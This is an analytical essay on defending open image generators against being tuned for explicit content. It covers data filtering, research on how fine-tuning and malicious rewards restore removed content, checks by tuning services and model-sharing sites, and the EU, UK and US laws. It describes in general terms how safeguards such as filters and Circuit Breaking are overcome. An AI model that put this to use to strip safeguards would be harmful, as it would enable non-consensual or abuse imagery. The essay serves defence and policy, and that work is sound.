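Safety tuning and immunisation both start with a generator that can already produce what the developer wants to prevent. A developer building a new model can instead remove explicit images from the training data. If the model never produced explicit images, a malicious reward would have nothing to reinforce. Similarly, Flow-GRPO could barely train a generator to produce anime cats when it had produced none before. But models trained on filtered data have still produced nudity, and anyone with the weights can train them on explicit images.

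### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. It trained the model on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned pictures, after a classifier had estimated each picture's chance of being explicit. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the cut-off was 0.1, so even pictures with a modest chance of being explicit were left out. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason, telling users that the company had to rule out either pictures of children or pornographic pictures because a model that allowed both would be too dangerous.

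Whiddington (2022) reported in *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* that some users called the filter censorship. The Decoder quoted a moderator of the Unstable Diffusion community, who argued that nothing stops an artist's brush from painting certain subjects. Users also complained that the model no longer imitated named artists, but Mostaque attributed that to a change in how the model processed prompts, not to the filter.

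Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1, which followed within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the first filter had wrongly removed many harmless pictures, which greatly reduced the number of people in the data and made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. The company raised the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 and trained the existing model further. The standard version got 220,000 training steps on top of version 2.0's 1.4 million. Microsoft's model catalogue page *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* lists the same change of cut-off for a higher-resolution version.

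Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content. It probably removed the most obvious examples, but a cut-off of 0.98 lets a lot of explicit material through. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, nine out of ten pictures with a score of 0.9 would be explicit, and all ten would stay in the data.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that later researchers got explicit pictures from the version 2 models. Microsoft's harmful reward also worked on version 2.1, so a reward can amplify explicit content in a model whose developer had filtered the data. That result is weak evidence about strict filtering, because the last stage of version 2.1's training used the loose cut-off.

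### F-Lite

F-Lite, an open-weight generator released in 2025 by the stock-picture company Freepik and the start-up Fal, is a more ambitious case. Freepik's *F Lite Model Card* describes training exclusively on about 80 million pictures that were copyright-safe and safe for work. It doesn't explain how anyone checked that the pictures were safe for work. That claim also covers only the part of the generator that Freepik and Fal trained. The text encoder and the component that compresses and decompresses pictures came from other projects.

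In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied beauty norms in pictures generated by F-Lite and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Their prompts described men, women and non-binary people by features such as eye colour, wrinkles or style. They generated 5,984 pictures and chose 600 from each model for rating. Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK rated the pictures, with three people rating each one. One of the ratings was for nudity or sexualised content, on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work).

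The paper's abstract says that 22% of the images contained explicit content despite safe-for-work training, but the results support a weaker claim. About 56% of the ratings were 1, 12% were 2 and 10% were 3, so the 22% consists of ratings from 4 to 6, which include sexualised pictures without nudity. The figure also combines both models, although only F-Lite was chosen for its safe-for-work training, and the paper gives no separate rate for it.

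F-Lite still produced nudity. Dinkar and colleagues include censored examples from both models, and they found no significant difference between the models' ratings (p = 0.76). This gives no sign that F-Lite's training data made it much safer, though it doesn't prove the two were equally explicit.

The prompts may explain some of the result. For half of the pictures, a language model first expanded the short prompt into a longer description, following instructions meant to avoid refusals. Some descriptions may therefore have been more suggestive than the original prompts. But the ratings didn't differ significantly between short and expanded prompts, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

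### How content survives a filter

The nudity in F-Lite's images could have come from mislabelled training pictures. Dinkar and colleagues note that nobody outside the project knows how good the safe-for-work labels were. A stock-image library might also count underwear advertisements or paintings of nudes as safe.

Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training collection that contains adult sexual content, to prevent models from producing abuse material. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated ways to find pictures of children. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. The researchers expected explicit content to be harder to filter because it is harder to define. Violence may be harder still, since the T2ISafety classifier was much less accurate on violent pictures than on sexual ones.

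A model can also combine things it learned separately, like the dolphin and the bicycle in the early reward experiments, so it may still be able to draw explicit pictures even if all of them were removed from its training data. A generator that has seen swimwear, sculpture and many ordinary photographs of people has learned most of what a nude picture contains. This may be what happened with F-Lite, but the study can't distinguish recombination from the effect of bad labels.

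A broader filter prevents more combinations. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of GLIDE, an early generator whose developers removed every picture with a person in it. Creţu and colleagues report that GLIDE's developers then couldn't get it to draw people. Removing every picture of people would be a very effective safeguard, but few users want a general-purpose generator that can't draw them.

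Fine-tuning is the hardest problem for open weights, because users can add back whatever the filter removed. Mostaque answered critics of version 2.0 by saying that they could fine-tune it on explicit pictures. Creative Bloq reported similar doubts about how restrictive the release would be once other people could add training data. Stability AI did a mild version of this itself with version 2.1, using further training to bring back the people that its first filter had removed.

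### Filtered and unfiltered image models compared

Creţu and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence on images. They trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public image collections, then tested them using a harmless subject in place of the illegal one. Human raters judged the pictures.

Filtering made the harmless subject only slightly harder to produce with prompts alone. After fine-tuning, the filtered models produced it about as easily as the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning could restore the subject even when the filter had missed nothing. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters of this kind give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

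They also propose a way to measure protection that works for any subject. The total time an attacker needs is

t₁ + t₂ × Q

where t₁ is the time spent on fine-tuning, t₂ the time to make and check one picture, and Q the number of pictures needed for a good chance of success. If each picture succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n pictures is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose a filter cuts the share of pictures with kites from 10% to 1%. A user who wants a 95% chance of at least one kite would then have to make 299 pictures instead of 29. At five seconds each, that takes about 25 minutes instead of two and a half. The tenfold reduction therefore delays a determined user very little. Creţu and colleagues say that a defence for open-weight models should aim to make t₁ comparable to the effort of training a model from scratch. Existing ways of adapting a model take far less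 effort than that.

No published test seems to compare how much training filtered and unfiltered image generators need to produce explicit images under the same malicious reward. The filtered model could resist a reward much longer than it resists example pictures, but an attacker could combine the two, as with TokenBuncher.

### Deep Ignorance

The strongest evidence that filtering can withstand later training comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A looser version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore them.

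The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activity for harmful text.

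These results are much better than any image defence has achieved, but O'Brien and colleagues interpret them cautiously. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they say a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining good training text, since the collection they used, together with its related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone attacking an image generator wouldn't face that obstacle, because explicit pictures are cheap and plentiful.

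O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. They tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harm than unfiltered ones. Nudity doesn't fit neatly into either group, but a model can learn most of what it needs to draw nudity from ordinary pictures of people, whereas it can't work out a specific laboratory finding from ordinary prose. I therefore expect filtering out nudity to protect an image generator less than filtering protected the language models filtered for precise facts. Filtering may work better for violent injuries, because ordinary pictures contain less of what a model would need to draw them.

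Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. Circuit Breaking helped in that case, and combining it with filtering worked better than either alone against several attacks. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with putting the missing information in the prompt. An image developer could combine filtering with an immunisation method such as GIFT, but it is unclear whether the two would reinforce each other.

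### What filtering costs

The best-known drawback is poorer anatomy, but the evidence for it is thin. Stability AI said that version 2.1 drew better anatomy and hands than 2.0, and that the first filter had removed too many pictures of people. It published no figures with these claims, and version 2.1 also had more training, which alone could have improved its pictures. Freepik acknowledges that F-Lite can produce malformed pictures, but the cause may be its small training set rather than the safe-for-work rule. According to the launch announcement, *F Lite*, the model was trained on 80 million pictures, compared with the usual billion or more.

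Creţu and colleagues found that filtering also made their models worse at generating subjects that often appear with what had been removed. Prompts for a playground were less likely to produce a playground, and prompts for a woman or a mother were less likely to produce a young woman. A filter for explicit pictures could distort related subjects in the same way, and Stability AI's account of the missing people suggests that its filter did.

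A strict filter would presumably also remove some medical pictures and works of art. Artists and other users complained about version 2.0. Their complaints are good evidence that they valued what they had lost, but don't measure how much worse the model became for serious work. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on medical uses.

Estimates of the computing required differ because they describe different situations. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) calls filtering computationally demanding and often impractical for large image models, and *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) says retraining on cleaned data takes a prohibitive amount of computing. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Image filters may need more, and Creţu and colleagues found that the best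 detectors needed substantial computing. But retraining the model usually takes the most computing.

The Decoder's *F Lite is an open AI image model built for copyright safety* reports that training F-Lite took two months on 64 graphics processors, or roughly 90,000 processor-hours. Filtering out explicit images adds comparatively little to the cost of training a new model, but a developer who has already trained one would have to pay for training again.

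## Tuning services, model-sharing sites and the law

Filtering, safety tuning and immunisation all work inside the model, and someone who holds the weights can usually undo them with enough training. Other parties hold the remaining controls. A company that runs a tuning service can monitor the training itself, a model-sharing site can examine the finished file, and lawmakers can penalise making, offering or using a tool.

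### What a tuning service can check

A hosted service can verify customers' identities, limit what new accounts may do and record who ordered each job. These measures deter people who want to stay anonymous, but they reveal little about what an established customer intends.

A tuning service can also screen the training data by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and running classifiers on the rest. OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, has excluded training images that show people, faces or children. But in the KAIST experiments, training on harmless pictures of Pokémon weakened safety tuning. In reward fine-tuning, the customer may not upload any pictures, because the model generates the images it trains on.

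The provider therefore has to examine the reward as well. It can read a simple scoring rule, but nobody can tell what a learned reward model prefers by looking at its weights. For a learned model, the provider could run a matched-picture test like the one in the Princeton and Harvard audit, with the same person in ordinary and revealing clothes. If the reward gives the revealing pictures 0.5 more on average, their share would rise from 1% to 11% under the ideal amplification formula with β = 0.2. The reward might still behave differently on pictures the provider didn't think to test, so it makes sense to also look at the highest-scoring pictures during training, which are already on the provider's computers.

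The last check is on the tuned model's outputs. The provider can run the same prompts before and after the job, including ordinary requests for pictures of people, and have a classifier that wasn't used in the training judge the results. A small test can easily miss rare content. If the model makes a harmful picture 0.1% of the time, the provider would need about 3,000 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This check is the provider's final chance to stop the job if the customer can download the tuned weights. A provider that keeps the weights on its own computers can continue to filter pictures and close the account later.

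Some tuning services for text models already let customers supply a reward. In 2025 OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning for a reasoning model, with the customer defining the grader that scores the model's answers. Image-tuning services have usually asked for example pictures instead, as Black Forest Labs' service for FLUX did when it launched in January 2025. It is unclear whether any hosted image-tuning service accepts a customer's own reward. Customers who rent computing power can run any training algorithm, and the rental company normally knows little beyond who is paying.

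### Testing before an open release

An open-weight developer has to check its model before release. According to the model card for FLUX.1 Kontext dev, an open-weight picture editor from 2025, Black Forest Labs filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images, and did further safety tuning. The card also describes outside testers who tried to get abusive pictures from the model with prompts and reference images. The licence requires anyone who runs the model to filter its outputs or review them by hand.

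Tests of that kind estimate what the released model does, and Microsoft's experiment showed how much a modest amount of further training can change that behavior. Some developers of language models also test what a model can do after such training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it. The developer of an image generator could similarly train it with a malicious reward and publish the rate of harmful outputs after various amounts of training.

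### Models of real people

Model-sharing sites distribute models that have already been trained. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict particular real people. Most were on Civitai, a site where users share image models and adapters. People had downloaded the models just under 15 million times since Civitai opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each.

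The researchers examined more than 2,000 of these models in detail. All were built on Flux or Stable Diffusion, and 96% targeted women, ranging from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. The models' descriptions suggested that many were meant for making sexual pictures. The hosting sites' terms ostensibly prohibited this, but the study found loopholes and weak enforcement.

Hawkins and colleagues think their count is only a fraction of the total. But downloads don't measure how many images people made, and one person can download many models. The figures also concern a different kind of fine-tuning from Microsoft's. A model normally learns a private person's face from photographs, and a reward for explicit content wouldn't teach it that face.

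In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned content depicting real people, so the study mostly describes the site before the ban. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar problem on Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models. AI Forensics, a European watchdog, investigated image tools there and found that seven of nine leading tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a share that must come from a larger group than those nine.

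A site can search the descriptions of its models for names, and it can run a suspicious model on test prompts before listing it. The second check takes more computation but is harder to avoid with a misleading description. Neither check affects copies that users have already downloaded.

### Figures on abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it, reported in January 2026 that it had found 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Euronews (2026) reports a 26,385% rise in AI-made abuse imagery since 2024 without naming a source. The charity's counts amount to a rise of 26,362%, so the Euronews figure may refer only to videos.

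The percentage is so large partly because the count started at 13. The counts also depend on where analysts look and which reports they receive, but a rise from 13 to thousands is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The figures do not show how often people used reward fine-tuning, because an analyst who finds a video can seldom tell whether its maker used an untuned model, an adapter trained on examples or a model trained with a reward.

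### The wording of the EU ban

A ban on certain AI systems began to apply across the European Union on 2 December 2026. It is part of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's original proposal contained no such ban, and the Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026.

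The law forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using two kinds of AI system. The first generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, as defined in an earlier EU directive, unless national law provides a defence.

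Taken alone, these words could cover almost any capable image generator. A further paragraph narrows them. A provider, meaning the person or company that develops a system and supplies it, breaks the law only if

- the system's intended purpose is to make the banned material, or
- its design makes that outcome reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification", and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

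A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system, breaks the law only by using it in order to make banned material, so producing such material by accident is not a violation.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU list data cleaning, refusal training and output filters among the possible safeguards. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Euronews described the provisional agreement in May as requiring developers to build permanent safety blocks into their core software. The final text requires less, which is sensible because nobody has shown a permanent safeguard for open weights.

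The ban doesn't cover much of what malicious rewards can produce, including violent pictures and explicit pictures of adults who don't exist. A generator that PickScore had made more likely to sexualise women in general would fall under the ban only if it could also produce explicit pictures of identifiable people and lacked adequate safeguards.

### Whether it reaches someone who fine-tunes

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to undress real people in images and sells access to it. The company is a provider, and its system's purpose is to produce banned material, so adding a filter would not make the system legal unless it changed that purpose. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is treated as having made a new system and is liable for it.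 The original developer is not automatically responsible for what the company did.

It is harder to tell whether the ban covers a hobbyist who shares a tuned model for free. Under the AI Act, supplying a system counts as making it available on the market only in the course of a commercial activity, though that can include giving it away. The ban also applies to AI systems, and under the Act a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. It is therefore uncertain whether uploading a LoRA adapter alone would break the ban, even if the adapter had no other use.

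Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and shows nobody the images is probably outside the ban, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) says the ban applies to any deliberate use of AI for these purposes, which seems too broad. However, the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so an authority might argue that the hobbyist is a provider. Criminal law can apply whether or not the ban does, and for abuse imagery it often covers possession as well as distribution.

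The original developer's responsibility depends mostly on what counts as a significant technical modification. The filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion probably wouldn't be adequate by itself, because users could switch it off so easily. Reward fine-tuning needs a training run and a scorer, so it seems much more likely to count as significant. Loading someone else's adapter falls between the two, because it takes almost no skill but the adapter may have taken a long training run to produce. If regulators judged only the final user's effort, a developer could become responsible for what its model does with a stranger's adapter.

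The European Commission may settle some of this with guidelines. It published a draft on the day the ban took effect, which is open for comment until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*).

### Enforcement in the first days

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing apps. None of the four is mainly a site for sharing open models.

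Enforcement started unevenly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises an article in Politico, reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still reachable on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator, 15 months after the deadline for doing so, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. It is too early to judge the law by its first day, but the missing regulators are a more lasting problem than the websites that haven't closed yet.

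### The UK offence and the US Act

The UK government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025. The bill would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Fine-tuning is a way of adapting a generator, so the offence would apply to someone who did it at home and shared nothing. It would not apply to a model tuned only for explicit pictures of adults. The bill was still before Parliament in early 2026, and the offence may since have come into force.

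The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, covers images, not the tools that make them. It immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones, with sentences of up to two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. A model's weights aren't an intimate image, so a site could probably host the model and still comply with the Act, as long as it removed any offending sample images.

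| | EU ban | UK offence | US TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Supplying or using a system | Making, having or supplying a tool | Publishing pictures |
| Intimate pictures of real adults | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning at home, with nothing shared | Probably not | Yes, if the tool is for abuse imagery | No |
| Selling access to a model tuned for banned pictures | Yes | Yes, if the tool is for abuse imagery | Not by itself |
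| Violent pictures that aren't sexual | No | No | No |
| Status | Applies since 2 December 2026 | In a bill before Parliament in early 2026 | Fully in effect since 19 May 2026 |

Other laws in each jurisdiction may cover what these leave out. For example, EU law requires member states to criminalise sharing some manipulated intimate images.

### Permission to test

Developers have to test a safeguard against abuse imagery to show that it works, but a test that breaks the safeguard may create an illegal picture. The EU law's recitals, which explain its purpose, include red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and evaluation among the legitimate activities that the ban on abuse material should not prevent. But they tie this to a defence under national law, so a tester's protection may differ between member states.

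For intimate images of adults, the law has no matching exception for testers. It bans use only for the purpose of making such images, and a tester could argue that their purpose was to measure the safeguard. Testing with consenting adults is safer, since the ban covers only images made without consent.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test, under strict conditions, whether models can produce abuse imagery. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives no comparable permission, and other US federal laws forbid making or possessing such images. Researchers without legal protection can test with a harmless subject instead, as Creţu and colleagues did. Such tests show how a defence works in general but can't confirm that a particular model is safe.

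### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release worry most about who will be liable. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked legislators not to jeopardise open-source development through overregulation. According to Köver, the group's reasoning is that if developers had to answer for every conceivable misuse by other people, free research would suffer and the market would go to the few large companies that already dominate it. A large company can afford lawyers and a hosted service with filters, but a university group that publishes weights cannot supervise the people who download them.

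AlgorithmWatch also asked for reasonable safeguards with continuous monitoring, and for mandatory consent whenever a system depicts a real person, so it was not defending the undressing apps. Those requests are hard to reconcile with open weights, because a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer or make the user ask for consent.

Supporters of restriction emphasize the harm to the person pictured. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, argued that for too long, victims had to seek a remedy after discovering an image. In TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, he describes the ban as "stopping it at source". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament and one of the ban's architects, told Entrevue that he wanted to tackle the technology itself instead of reprimanding platforms. Removing a picture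 after it has spread can't undo the humiliation, and many people can copy it in the 48 hours that the TAKE IT DOWN Act allows for removal.

Some critics accept the law's aim but object to the law itself. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital-rights groups, says that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong process even though the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects a moderate benefit. He told Entrevue that the law will make such images harder to create and should at least force large companies to think more about safeguards.

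The final text reflects much of the argument for openness. It lets developers build capable generators, and it takes open-source release into account in setting what corrections are expected after someone reports misuse. But publishing a model's weights does not end the developer's responsibility. The two sides still disagree about whether developers are responsible for fine-tuning they could easily have foreseen. Holding a developer responsible makes more sense when the new model draws real people much more convincingly than the older ones already available. Measurements of how much training it takes to defeat a model's safeguards would help regulators decide such cases, but developers of image models rarely publish them.
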